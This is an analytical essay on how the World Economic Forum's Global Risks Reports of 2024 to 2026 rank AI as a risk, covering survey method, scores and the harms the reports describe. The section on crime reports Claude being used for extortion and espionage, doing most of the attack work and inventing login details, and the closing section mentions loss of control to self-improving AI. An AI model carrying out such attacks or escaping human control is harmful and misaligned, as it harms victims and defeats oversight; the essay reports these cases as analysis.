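# AI as a long-term risk in the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report 2024

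## The report, its survey and the new entry for AI

The World Economic Forum, best known for its annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland, publishes the Global Risks Report every year. Each edition ranks global risks, from extreme weather to war, using a survey of people in the Forum's network, and discusses some of them at length. The 2024 edition, the 19th, was the first to list "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as a separate risk. Respondents ranked it 29th of 34 risks over two years and 6th over ten.

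The World Economic Forum is a not-for-profit foundation, founded in 1971 and based in Geneva. According to its *Our Institutional Framework*, the Swiss authorities gave it the status of an international organisation for public-private cooperation in 2015. It does not make laws or regulate anyone. The survey's respondents come from its network of people in senior posts.

A core team of Ellissa Cavaciuti-Wishart, Sophie Heading and Kevin Kohler developed the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), in partnership with the insurance broking and consulting firm Marsh McLennan and the insurer Zurich Insurance Group. The rankings come from the survey alone. The chapters that interpret them also draw on contributions from 55 Forum colleagues and on interviews and workshops with more than 160 experts between May and October 2023. The dangers described in the AI chapter are therefore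 arguments made by its writers and the experts they consulted, not a summary of what respondents had in mind when they scored AI. The Forum says the findings do not necessarily represent its own views or those of its members and partners.

The Forum defines a "global risk" as the possibility of an event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". This is a higher threshold than in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2022* (2022), which required only significant harm to "several countries or industries". Neither definition sets a minimum probability.

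### How the survey works

The Forum has run its Global Risks Perception Survey for nearly two decades. It surveys its own "communities", which span industries, regions and generations, according to the Forum's *Who we are*. The respondents are not a random sample of experts or any other population.

The survey for the 2024 edition ran from 4 September to 9 October 2023 and received 1,852 responses, of which the World Economic Forum kept 1,490. It excluded people who answered only the questions about themselves or spent less than two minutes on the form. It also removed apparent duplicates, which it identified from browser cookies or from partial responses whose internet address and demographic answers matched a complete one. In the question used for the ranking, 1,312 people rated at least one risk over two years, and 1,311 did so over ten. The Forum's notes on method don't include counts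 for individual risks, so the number who rated AI may be lower still.

Respondents rated the severity of each of the 34 risks from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The Forum asked them to consider the global impact on populations, the economy or environmental resources. It then calculated a severity score for each risk in each period, using the simple average of the ratings, and ranked the risks in each period from highest score to lowest.

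The Forum did not ask separately about probability. It asked for the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk, which a respondent could read as how bad the risk would be if it happened, or as how bad it will probably be after accounting for the odds. These readings can give very different scores for AI, because people disagree enormously about the odds of the worst outcomes. Averages also hide disagreement. A panel split evenly between 1s and 7s gets the same severity score as a panel in which everybody answers 4.

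The survey had other parts, and AI appears in them unevenly:

- For the year ahead, respondents picked up to five likely crises from a list of 20. AI in general was not on that list, but "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" was.
- To map how risks set each other off, the Forum showed each respondent ten risks at random from the full 34 and asked which others, up to five, each would be likely to trigger. The published map leaves out any link that fewer than 25% of respondents named. A risk with a strong enough link to another is a risk driver. Only 1,049 people completed any of this part.
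- For risks that they had rated 6 or 7 over ten years, respondents chose up to three of nine approaches to reducing them, such as global treaties, national regulation or research. Here 952 people answered.

Of the respondents, 48% worked in the private sector, 19% in academia, 12% in government, 10% in civil society and 9% in international organisations. Men made up 61% of the sample, and 54% of respondents were in their forties or fifties. Europe was home to 38% of respondents, Northern America to 18%, and Eastern Asia, which includes China, Japan and South Korea, to 5%. The Forum weighted every respondent equally in the global ranking, so the groups with the most respondents had the most influence on it.

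The Forum calls the survey respondents experts. It recorded their areas of expertise, but its published breakdown of the sample covers only gender, age, region and type of organisation, so it is unclear how many of them knew much about AI.

The report also includes results from the Executive Opinion Survey, in which over 11,000 business leaders in 113 economies chose the five risks most threatening to their own country over the next two years. They chose from a list of 36 risks, which also included an AI item. The report presents these answers by country and does not use them in the global ranking.

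### Where the entry came from

The survey covered AI well before AI had its own entry. In the 2022 edition, the nearest item was "adverse outcomes of technological advances". The World Economic Forum listed AI first among five examples of these technologies, followed by brain-computer interfaces, biotechnology, geo-engineering and quantum computing.

That item came 8th in one of the 2022 edition's long-term lists, but this is not comparable with AI's 6th place two years later because the list measured timing, not severity. It ranked risks by the share of respondents who expected them to become a critical threat to the world in five to ten years, which was 14.9% for technological advances. To measure severity, the survey had respondents choose nine of 37 risks and rank them by potential damage over ten years, with points for each place, according to the World Economic Forum's technical notes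 to that edition. No technological risk came out among the most severe.

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2023* (2023) renamed the item "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies" and added the metaverse to the examples, with AI still listed first. This edition used the same 1-to-7 ratings over two and ten years as the 2024 one, which makes it a better basis for comparison. Frontier technologies ranked last of 32 risks over two years and 18th over ten. BRINK News reported in *Longer-Term Risks Dominated by Technological and Environmental Concerns* that their severity score was 35.9% higher for the long term than for the short term, the largest such rise of any risk.

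In the 2024 results, AI ranks low as a near-term risk and high as a long-term one. The parent item had the same pattern in the earlier survey. The Forum closed that survey on 5 October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the pattern predates the public excitement about chatbots.

The World Economic Forum revised its list of risks for 2024. In Appendix B, it names seven additions, including censorship and surveillance, climate tipping points, and labour shortages. It lists AI separately, as a risk "split out" of frontier technologies, and says it also divided natural disasters into extreme weather and disasters unrelated to weather. The Forum says it added the seven risks because of observed trends, but it gives no reason for splitting out AI. The obvious guess is that it was responding to ChatGPT, which was released between the previous survey and this one.

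AI was already a concern for the Forum, but respondents could not score it separately until that autumn. Before then, a respondent who feared AI but not quantum computing had to give both a single score.

After the split, frontier technologies without AI again ranked last over two years and came 24th over ten, which suggests that AI had accounted for much of the long-term concern about the old combined item. This is only suggestive, because ranks are hard to compare between editions. The Forum removed three risks from the 2024 list because they described failures of governance. All three had ranked above frontier technologies in the 2023 ten-year ranking, at 1st, 2nd and 12th, so removing them would by itself have raised the item from 18th to 15th. Seven additions and some mergers changed the order further.

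### What the entry covers

In Appendix A, the World Economic Forum defines the AI risk as "intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI and related technological capabilities" "on individuals, businesses, ecosystems and/or economies". The definition mentions generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) in brackets. It follows the wording used in 2022 and 2023 but replaces technological advances in general with AI.

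The definition seems to cover almost any large harm from AI. "Intended" covers deliberate misuse, and "unintended" covers accidents and side effects. Mass layoffs would qualify, as would faulty medical advice on a large enough scale or a system that escapes human control. Many of the other definitions list examples to guide respondents, but this one has only the bracketed mention of generative AI. Two people who both rated AI at 6 may have feared unrelated harms, and the severity score doesn't show which ones.

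The Forum's 2023 definition of weapons of mass destruction included "autonomous AI weapons". The corresponding item in 2024 covers only biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological hazards, and AI weapons aren't named elsewhere in the list. A respondent who worried about them might have scored them under the AI risk, interstate armed conflict, or both.

Wide as the definition is, much of what people fear from AI also had a line elsewhere among the 34 risks. The clearest overlaps are these:

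| Separate risk in the survey | What the Forum means by it | An example involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | Persistent false information, deliberate or not, that spreads widely through media networks and shifts public opinion towards distrust in facts and authority | Faked video of a candidate |
| Cyber insecurity | Use of cyber weapons and tools for warfare, espionage or crime, including ransomware and data theft | Malware that a model helped to write |
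| Censorship and surveillance | Pervasive observation, or suppression of communication and ideas, that significantly infringes human and civil rights | Automated face recognition in public places |
| Technological power concentration | Control of critical technological assets, capabilities or knowledge by a few individuals, businesses or states | A handful of companies owning the strongest models |
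| Unemployment | Structural worsening of work prospects or standards, including displacement due to automation | Software that replaces office staff |

None of these five definitions mentions AI by name, and the Forum published no rule for deciding which item a given worry belongs to. Someone who feared faked videos before an election could raise the score for misinformation, for AI, or for both. The Forum linked misinformation to AI in the survey question about the year ahead, but not in the misinformation item that respondents rated for severity in the same survey. The AI risk's severity score therefore leaves out an unknown amount of worry about AI that respondents recorded under other risks.

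Of the risks that overlap with the AI entry, technological power concentration is the most likely to mislead a reader. It goes back to an item called "digital power concentration" in the 2022 and 2023 editions, and it covers any key technology, not only AI. The Forum discusses it together with the AI risk in the chapter "AI in charge", where the dominance of a few companies and states is a large part of the argument. But the survey scores it as a separate item, so AI's 6th place does not measure the danger that a few companies will control the technology.

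## What the survey found and what it can show

Respondents in autumn 2023 rated the severity of the AI risk at 5.3 out of 7 over ten years, which placed it 6th of 34 risks. Over two years, they rated it at about 3.6, which placed it 29th. No other risk climbed as many places from the two-year list to the ten-year list.

### The scores behind the ranks

The World Economic Forum published the spread of ratings for AI as well as its rank:

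| Rating | Over two years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (high) | 5% | 27% |
| 6 | 7% | 24% |
| 5 | 16% | 22% |
| 4 | 20% | 13% |
| 3 | 23% | 8% |
| 2 | 21% | 4% |
| 1 (low) | 8% | 2% |

The average score is the sum of each rating multiplied by the share of respondents who chose it. For the two-year period, this is (7 × 0.05) + (6 × 0.07) + (5 × 0.16) + (4 × 0.20) + (3 × 0.23) + (2 × 0.21) + (1 × 0.08) = 3.56. The same calculation for the ten-year period gives 5.29, which matches the Forum's 5.3. AI's average score is therefore about 1.7 points higher for the ten-year period than for the two-year period.

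The panel's ratings clustered rather than splitting between extremes. For the ten-year outlook, 51% of ratings were 6 or 7 and only 14% were 3 or lower. For the two-year outlook, most were between 2 and 5.

AI's jump of 23 places looks more dramatic than the change in its score. Biodiversity loss had the largest rise in score of any risk, two points, but moved only 17 places, from 20th to 3rd. The two-year scores are so close together that a small difference in score can mean a large difference in rank. Critical change to Earth systems, the survey's name for climate tipping points, ranked 11th over two years with an average of about 4.0, calculated the same way. AI ranked 18 places lower but scored less than half a point less. Its score of 3.6 is only a little below the middle of the scale, so its rank of 29th makes respondents seem more dismissive of the near-term danger than their scores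 do.

Of the 34 risks, 33 scored higher over ten years than over two, with inflation the only exception, so AI's rise is not unusual in itself. Respondents were more pessimistic about the longer term in general, with 63% expecting a turbulent or stormy world in ten years and 30% expecting one in two years. A longer period also leaves more time for things to go wrong. AI's rise needs explaining because it was larger than most. The Forum says AI's place "likely" reflects the possibly systemic or even existential nature of the risk, but this is its guess about what respondents were thinking.

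### Who was worried, and about what

Respondents from government and the private sector ranked AI 5th among risks over the next ten years, behind four environmental risks. Those from international organisations ranked it 6th, those from civil society 8th and those from academia 9th. None of the five groups ranked it in the top ten over the next two years.

AI made the ten-year top ten in every group. The finding that academics came last is less certain, because the World Economic Forum published the groups' ranks without the scores, and the gaps between them could be tiny. Some of the groups were also small. About 127 respondents came from international organisations, and if their ratings varied as much as everyone else's, chance alone could shift that group's average by about a quarter of a point in either direction, which could easily move AI a few places in its ranking.

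To learn what lay behind the scores, the Forum put a follow-up question to anyone who gave a risk the maximum rating of 7. For AI over ten years that was 27% of raters, or roughly 350 people if everyone who answered the ten-year question rated AI. The Forum lists these "key concerns":

- misinformation and disinformation
- job loss and displacement
- criminal use and cyberattacks
- bias and discrimination
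- the use of AI in critical decisions by organisations and states
- the integration of AI into weapons and warfare

Alongside these, the report mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as "learning to accomplish any human or animal task". The wording doesn't make clear whether respondents raised AGI or the Forum added it. Elsewhere in the chapter, the Forum says "many" respondents worried about sudden and widespread access to generative AI. It also says "numerous" respondents were more concerned about technological power in the hands of the unelected than about power concentrated in government.

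The Forum published no counts for these answers, so nobody outside it can tell how many people mentioned weapons. The answers also come only from the most worried respondents, those who rated AI a 7. More people rated it 5 or 6, and the Forum did not ask them why.

The list does show that the labels overlap, though. Respondents mentioned misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks under AI, even though each had a separate entry among the 34 risks. Some of AI's 5.3 therefore reflects concern about harms that the survey also counted elsewhere.

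In the two-year ranking, respondents seem to have recorded their worries about AI under other risks. Misinformation ranked 1st and cyber insecurity 4th, while "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 29th. Asked in the same survey to pick up to five likely crises for 2024, 53% of respondents chose AI-generated misinformation, second only to extreme weather at 66%. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) offers much the same explanation for AI's similarly low rank two years later: respondents saw its risks as "relatively distant", or as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and misinformation.

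### The "only" drivers of the AI risk

According to the World Economic Forum, respondents highlighted cyber insecurity and technological power concentration as "the only risk drivers" of the AI risk. The way the Forum built its map of risks doesn't support the suggestion that the panel considered and rejected the other 31 candidates.

Each of the 1,049 respondents judged only ten of the 34 risks, so about 309 at most judged any given one. The map also leaves out links below the 25% cut-off. If that means 25% of those who saw the risk, which is the only reading that makes much sense, about 77 people had to name a link for it to appear on the map.

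The cut-off is also fairly demanding. Someone who picked the maximum of five consequences at random from the 33 other risks would include AI 15% of the time, so respondents had to choose a link to AI a good deal more often than chance for it to be published. A percentage based on 300 people can easily be off by five points, so links at 23% and 27% are practically the same result, but the Forum would publish only the second.

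"Only" therefore means that two risks met the threshold. Respondents may still have seen a connection between, for example, armed conflict and dangerous AI. The Global Risks Report 2024 itself argues that "tech wars" driven by national security could outstrip efforts to regulate AI. That may well be right, but the map provides no evidence for it.

By the 2026 edition, the pair were no longer the only drivers. The World Economic Forum's survey for that edition used the same random selection and 25% rule. Respondents named the AI risk as a leading consequence of frontier technologies, behind cyber insecurity and misinformation. Technological power concentration was no longer a separate entry, and the list had a combined item for the concentration of strategic resources and technologies.

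### The 2025 and 2026 editions

The World Economic Forum has repeated the severity question twice since the 2024 report. *The Global Risks Report 2025* draws on over 900 respondents, and the 2026 edition on 1,302.

| Edition | When respondents answered | Risks on the list | AI over two years | AI over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | September to October 2023 | 34 | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | September to October 2024 | 33 | 31st | 6th |
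| 2026 | August to September 2025 | 33 | 30th | 5th |

The ranking changed very little. In the 2026 edition, natural resource shortages fell from 4th to 6th, and misinformation and AI each moved up one place. AI could therefore have risen to 5th without any increase in its score.

The World Economic Forum put more emphasis on the difference between the two-year and ten-year lists. In the 2026 edition, AI ranked 30th on the first and 5th on the second, the largest rise of any risk, although biodiversity loss again had the largest increase in score. Both rankings come from the same survey, so the difference between them doesn't measure change since the previous year. The Nightly's *Tariffs and AI's downside pose top global risks for business* incorrectly described AI as having moved from 30th "as of last year" to 5th in the latest rankings. AI's position had changed by one place on each list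 since the previous edition.

AI's two-year rank had not begun to climb by 2025, as it might have if respondents in 2023 had expected the danger to build steadily over the decade. By this measure, respondents in the third survey saw serious harm from AI as about as far off as those in the first had. But two years is a short time in which to look for such a trend, and a rank also depends on the other risks on the list. By 2025 respondents were preoccupied with trade conflict and war.

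In the 2026 edition, respondents also described their outlook for five categories of risk, and technology was the one they were relatively relaxed about. Over two years, 32% expected a calm or stable technological outlook, and over ten years 18% did. This is surprising given AI's high long-term rank, but apparently a person can regard AI as one of the most severe risks of the coming decade and be less gloomy about technology as a whole than about the climate or geopolitics.

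### Business leaders and their own countries

The Executive Opinion Survey shows a much clearer change. Between April and August 2023, business leaders put AI among the top five risks in three of 113 economies: Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where it came 3rd, and Benin, where it came 5th. AI was not in the top five in the United States, where executives put an economic downturn first. This count comes from the country lists in the report's 2024 edition.

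The World Economic Forum's 2026 edition listed 20 such countries out of 116, up from three two years earlier. AI ranked first in three of the 20, and it ranked 4th on average in South-Eastern Asia. The later survey ran from March to June 2025 and offered 34 risks, down from 36, but that change is too small to explain the increase in countries.

So business leaders became more worried about AI as a near-term risk over a period in which the Forum's global panel hardly changed its assessment. Differences between the questions could explain this. Executives chose the five risks "most likely to pose the biggest threat" to their own country, so they had to consider probability and could pick only a few risks. The global panel rated every risk separately for its worldwide impact. A company director who expects AI to upend the local job market within two years has good reason to pick it in the executive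 survey and could still give it a 3 in the global one.

The country results are rough because about 11,000 executives were spread over 113 economies. That is fewer than 100 in each on average, so a few answers could push a risk into or out of a top five. The increase is still large enough to take seriously, and it counts against citing AI's flat two-year rank as evidence that leaders aren't worried about the near term.

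### How much weight the ranking can bear

The survey's most obvious weakness is that it didn't ask separately about probability, but the other ranks give some idea of how respondents dealt with this. Biological, chemical and nuclear hazards, an item that includes the release of nuclear weapons, ranked only 26th over ten years. Disasters unrelated to weather, which include asteroid strikes, ranked 33rd. If respondents had been rating how bad each risk would be at its worst, both should have been near the top. The World Economic Forum attributes the low rank of non-weather disasters partly to their being a "tail risk", meaning an extreme but improbable one.

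Most respondents seem to have taken the odds into account, at least loosely. If so, AI's 6th place means they thought substantial harm was fairly likely within ten years, but it would be poor evidence that they feared human extinction. A respondent could give a score of 6 because they were nearly certain of widespread job losses, or because they saw a small chance of something far worse.

With around 1,300 ratings, chance accounts for less than a tenth of a point in AI's average score, so a repeat of the survey among similar people would probably produce nearly the same result. But the respondents came from the Forum's network, so the score measures only that network's opinion. The mix of sectors within the network seems to have limited influence. AI's long-term rank barely changed between the 2024 and 2026 editions, although the private sector, which ranked AI relatively high in 2024, fell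 from 48% to 38% of the sample and academia grew from 19% to 24%. No reweighting of the sample can show how people outside the network would have answered.

The report's partners, Marsh McLennan and Zurich Insurance Group, are in a business that gains when clients take risks seriously. Partners can influence which topics get attention and how alarming they sound, which is a fair reason to read the chapters with some care. The partnership is a weaker objection to the ranking, which the World Economic Forum calculated from respondents' ratings. In the 2025 and 2026 editions, the Forum describes itself as the exclusive producer and thanks the two companies for their help with previous editions. AI ranked 6th in the 2025 edition and 5th in the 2026 edition, so its high place did not depend on the partnership.

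It is very hard to say whether the panel was right, because a severity of 5.3 has no unit and no event in 2034 would show that the correct figure had been 4 or 6. The Forum says in the preface to the 2026 edition that the report "does not offer predictions", but it sometimes looks back at its own rankings. In the 2025 edition, it noted that 23% of respondents chose armed conflict between or within states as the most likely crisis of the year, and that the survey two years earlier had "overlooked" it as a leading two-year risk.

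Geoeconomic confrontation, the survey's term for sanctions, tariffs and similar measures, is another example. Respondents in 2023 ranked it 14th for the two years to 2026. As 2026 approached, the panel ranked it first both for that year and for the two years ahead. The two cases suggest that the panel's near-term rankings reflect current news more than they predict later events, though neither proves that the earlier panel judged badly given what it knew.

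A similar comparison for AI is less informative than it looks, because most of the apparent change comes from the form of the question. In the 2023 survey, AI ranked 29th for the two years to 2026. In 2025, it ranked 8th when the Forum asked which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. Only 4% of respondents, about 50 people, picked AI, but that was enough for 8th place because the answers were spread over 33 risks. The same 2025 survey ranked AI 30th for severity over two years. AI's 6th place over the long term refers to a period that runs until 2034.

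## The harms the report describes, checked against events

The chapter "AI in charge" draws mainly on expert analysis, not the survey, to describe how AI could do serious harm by 2034. The web version of the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) describes each long-term future it discusses as "only one of a multiplicity of possibilities". The chapter gives no probabilities and hedges most of the harms with "could" or "may". Events can hardly refute such claims, but they can show whether the steps leading to each harm are happening.

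### A supply chain with few suppliers

An AI model depends on a long chain of companies. Chip designers such as Nvidia send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for others, and the foundry prints the circuits with lithography machines. Cloud companies buy the finished chips and rent out computing power. Developers use that power to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many applications are built on. The World Economic Forum argued that a few companies and countries dominate this chain and will continue to. High start-up costs, economies of scale, scarce specialists and private data keep newcomers out, and governments can only partly lower these barriers.

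If a government restricts exports of a mineral or a chip, costs rise at every later stage, and a country without access may have to give up its plans for advanced AI. Dominant companies could also set prices, weaken privacy and hold back competitors. The Forum's main example is healthcare. Companies could use data from fitness trackers to target advertising, discriminate in health insurance or monitor employees. Medical research could shift towards the needs of wealthy people, who can afford the devices that collect the data. When a diagnostic system makes a mistake, a powerful supplier could leave its customer to take the blame.

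The Forum gave market shares for several stages of the chain. Three of them compare with recent figures as follows:

| Stage | Share in the 2024 edition | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia 95% of the graphics chips (GPUs) used for machine learning | Nvidia about 90% of AI accelerators (August) |
| Chip-making | TSMC about 56%, Samsung nearly 12% | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9% (second quarter) |
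| Cloud computing | Amazon about 32%, Microsoft 22% | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19% (third quarter) |

Chip-making has become much more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC's market share reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung's share has halved, and China's SMIC, at 5.4%, has almost caught up with it, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). TrendForce, the source of these figures, attributes the industry's growth partly to tight supply of the advanced processes that AI chips need, in *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). TSMC does most of its advanced manufacturing in Taiwan, so an earthquake or a blockade there would probably do more damage now than when the Forum published its report.

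The Global Risks Report 2024 put the Dutch company ASML's share of the lithography market at 90%. That figure understated ASML's position, because no other company sold the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require. The Forum noted that Canon had announced a rival machine. Since then, the chipmaker TSMC has depended on ASML for its growth.

In chip design, the fall in Nvidia's market share from 95% to 90% may not be real. The newer figure comes from Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese article that gives no source for it, and it covers accelerators, a wider category than GPUs. The same article puts Nvidia's profit margin at 75%, about 20 points above its closest competitor's. That margin is a better sign of pricing power than market share. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company's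 dominance was also spreading from training models to running them for customers.

That dominance has two large gaps, though. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself. A share of chip sales probably misses much of what a company builds for itself. The other gap is China, where analysts expect local companies to supply 90% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The Forum described "a singular, globally integrated supply chain", but for AI chips that chain seems to be splitting.

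The cloud market has become a little less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft's combined share fell from 54% to 45%, while Google's reached 16%. But cloud companies do much more than AI, and ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Companies rarely disclose exact chip sales, and Epoch AI warns that its figures often carry significant uncertainty, so the size of the rise is less certain than the five companies' majority share.

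The Forum also expected companies at different stages to combine, for example through partnerships between model developers and cloud providers. Some developers have become cloud providers themselves. SpaceX, which acquired the AI developer xAI in 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, entered the top ten that year, with 3% and 2% of the market.

The prediction that supply would stay concentrated has held up well. The evidence for the harms that were supposed to follow is weaker. Nvidia's margin suggests that its customers pay a lot because they lack alternatives, but market share isn't evidence that anyone is misusing fitness data. It also matters which company has the power, since TSMC could halt much of the industry but has no say in how a hospital uses a model.

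In a box headed "The unelected billionaire", the report extends its argument from companies to their owners. The owner of a technology with both civilian and military uses can act alone in matters that once needed a state. The World Economic Forum thought that technology companies had so far mainly influenced regulation, but gave the use of civilian satellites in the Ukraine war as an example of more direct influence. It named nobody, but the obvious reference is to Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellites that Ukrainian forces have relied on. Since the takeover of xAI, Musk has controlled a satellite network, a leading AI developer and the world's sixth-largest cloud business. This gives one person more power than the box described. Ownership figures can't show whether he or anyone else will use such power for the kind of unilateral action the Forum feared.

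### When many systems share one supplier

The Forum bases its argument about critical systems on the same concentration. Banks and public services that build on a few foundation models share any weaknesses in those models, and an attacker who finds a weakness in one application could exploit it in all the others. Organisations that rent from one cloud company also stop working at the same time when that company has a fault. In the worst case, the failure paralyses critical infrastructure.

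An outage at Amazon's cloud business on 19 and 20 October 2025 is a good test of the cloud part of this argument. In its public summary, Amazon traced the outage to two automated programs that maintain the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. One program put an out-of-date set of addresses into use just before the other deleted that set as obsolete, which left the database with no address. Other Amazon services that relied on the database then failed, and full recovery took more than 14 hours. Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and Lloyds Bank had problems. The two programs were conventional automation, and AI did not cause the outage.

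A single fault therefore spread much as the Forum described, although "paralyzing" is too strong for a disruption that was mostly over within a day. The outage also shows that market share is a poor measure of this danger. Amazon had 29% of the cloud market in the quarter before the outage, but the fault began in one of its regions, Northern Virginia, and reached companies elsewhere because their services depended on that region, sometimes indirectly. A similar outage could happen even if Amazon's market share fell by another ten points.

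A more recent series of outages has a looser connection to AI. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage. But organisations are hurrying to repair security flaws that AI has found, and hasty repairs can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such repairs. If that is right, AI contributed to a failure in a way that the Forum had not considered.

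None of these cases tests the claim about foundation models. A shared flaw in a model could be worse than a cloud outage in one respect, because it can be harder to notice. A model may make the same subtle error in thousands of loan decisions for months before anyone finds it. But many businesses can switch models fairly easily, which limits the damage from a model that simply stops working.

The chapter also covers quantum computing, a related danger separate from AI. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the encryption that protects banks, power grids and hospitals, and criminals already steal encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. The Forum called such a breakthrough "arguably a tail risk" in 2024, and gave quantum computing its own section in the 2026 edition.

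### Unequal gains

The Forum expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Rich countries have most of the chips and specialists, so they gain first. Their companies then extend that lead by using AI to make the next advance. Poorer countries could miss out on improvements in medicine, education and productivity. They may also be less able to withstand AI-assisted crime and false information, and their regulators have fewer experts. The models they import could carry the cultural and political biases of the countries that built them, and governments could use some of the tools against their own citizens.

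Usage figures fit the first part of this account. In North America, 27% of the working-age population has adopted AI, compared with 9% in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to the report's 2026 edition. Only a handful of AI data centres are in developing regions. Access also depends on electricity, internet connections and data storage, which improvements to chatbots won't provide.

The threefold difference shows a gap, but two figures from one period can't show that it is growing. They also don't measure who earns the money from AI. If adoption in Sub-Saharan Africa reached 27% tomorrow, most of the fees would still go to foreign companies. The 2026 edition adds that populations AI doesn't reach also avoid some of its risks. This is true, but avoiding those risks does little for someone without a doctor.

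According to the 2024 chapter, poorer countries that supply critical minerals, such as Indonesia, Chile and Morocco, could use their position to bargain for better access to AI, and India might soon be large enough to compete directly. This makes a simple division between North and South less convincing, although a mineral-rich country can still have a population that hardly uses AI.

Within countries, the gains depend largely on jobs, which the 2024 edition covered in a separate chapter. It cited an estimate that changes including AI and the shift to clean energy would create 69 million jobs worldwide over five years and eliminate 83 million. The 2026 edition cited an estimate of 170 million jobs created and 92 million lost by 2030. In two years, a forecast net loss of 14 million jobs had become a net gain of 78 million. The periods differ and AI is only part of both totals, but a forecast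 that changes so easily from a loss to a gain deserves little weight. The 2026 edition also quoted a much more pessimistic view, that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years.

### Crime and biological weapons

Few companies can build the most advanced AI models, but almost anyone with an internet connection can use one, and the World Economic Forum saw this wide access as a danger in itself. A criminal who doesn't know how to write malware or run a disinformation campaign can learn from a model, so more people can attempt serious attacks.

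Cybercrime provides the clearest evidence that harms the report describes are happening. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to draft extortion demands. That November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 targets. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and the group broke into a small number of the targets. Claude also invented some login details and presented public information as stolen secrets, so the attackers could not rely on its output.

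Both accounts come from the company whose product the attackers used. It has some interest in showing how powerful the product is, but also in not looking careless, and few others could have seen the attacks in such detail. The extortion case matches the Forum's argument more closely, because one person did what would normally have taken a team. A state-backed group already has skilled hackers, so AI mainly gives it speed and scale.

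The Forum reasoned that lack of knowledge has historically kept non-state groups from using biological weapons. Language models could supply some of that knowledge and later help with laboratory work, while specialised design tools could help create new biological agents. It concluded that, without limits on access, "a wide spectrum of non-technical actors" could make more dangerous weapons.

That goes further than the evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to people with basic technical training. This is a reason to take the Forum's concern seriously, but the safeguards were a precaution, and Anthropic had not established that the model could give such help. Someone with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The 2026 edition is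 more careful about timing and says that small groups "may eventually" gain destructive capacities once reserved for superpowers.

### Faster wars

The chapter's military argument covers mistakes as much as malice. Armed forces are giving weapons more autonomy, and governments have not agreed on limits. In time, a system might select its own targets and decide to kill. It could misread posturing that human officers would recognise, such as a fighter jet flying close to a rival's airspace, and start a conflict that neither government wanted.

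Military use of AI has clearly spread. Russia and Ukraine have both used it for intelligence, autonomous systems and cyber warfare, as the World Economic Forum noted in 2026. But its use in an existing war is weak evidence about whether AI would start one by accident. Neither edition identifies a conflict that began because an AI system misinterpreted a signal.

The 2026 edition better describes what can go wrong while people remain in charge. Officers may trust a system too much, or accept its advice because it confirms what they already believe. An enemy could corrupt the system's training data, or fake orders and battlefield footage to deceive the people who check it. These are persuasive objections to the idea that human approval makes an automated decision safe. An officer who sees only what the machine provides has little basis for overruling it.

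Nuclear weapons raise the stakes of every such error. The steps in the Forum's argument are roughly these:

1. An automated early-warning system mistakes a missile test for an attack.
2. It recommends or begins a defensive response within seconds.
3. The other side's system detects the response and treats it as hostile.
4. Both sides escalate before their leaders have had time to talk or to question the original warning.

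The danger exists even if no computer is allowed to launch a missile. The 2024 chapter also pointed out that AI might help a country find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, including those held in reserve to retaliate. A government that feared losing its nuclear forces would have a reason to launch early in a crisis. Rivals could hardly detect the development of such a system, so they might assume the worst.

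A false alarm in 1983 gives the argument some support. A Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. A procedure that left no time for his doubts would have been more dangerous.

Speed can also help. If AI analyses a warning in ten seconds instead of five minutes, leaders have almost five more minutes to think. The risk rises only if governments use the time saved to respond sooner, and fear of being hit first gives them a motive to do so. In 2024 the Forum noted that governments had indicated they would keep nuclear weapons under human control. Two years later it reported that countries were starting to use AI in managing their stockpiles and in some areas of nuclear command, control and communications. Both statements can be true, but the second makes it more important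 to know what information the humans in control are given.

### Loss of control

The 2024 chapter says little about harm that AI could cause without misuse or war. It states that misuse "is not required for the implications to be profound", then gives one sentence to self-improving models with growing control over the physical world. The World Economic Forum was much blunter in 2026, when it called a loss of control to AI systems "the ultimate threat to societies".

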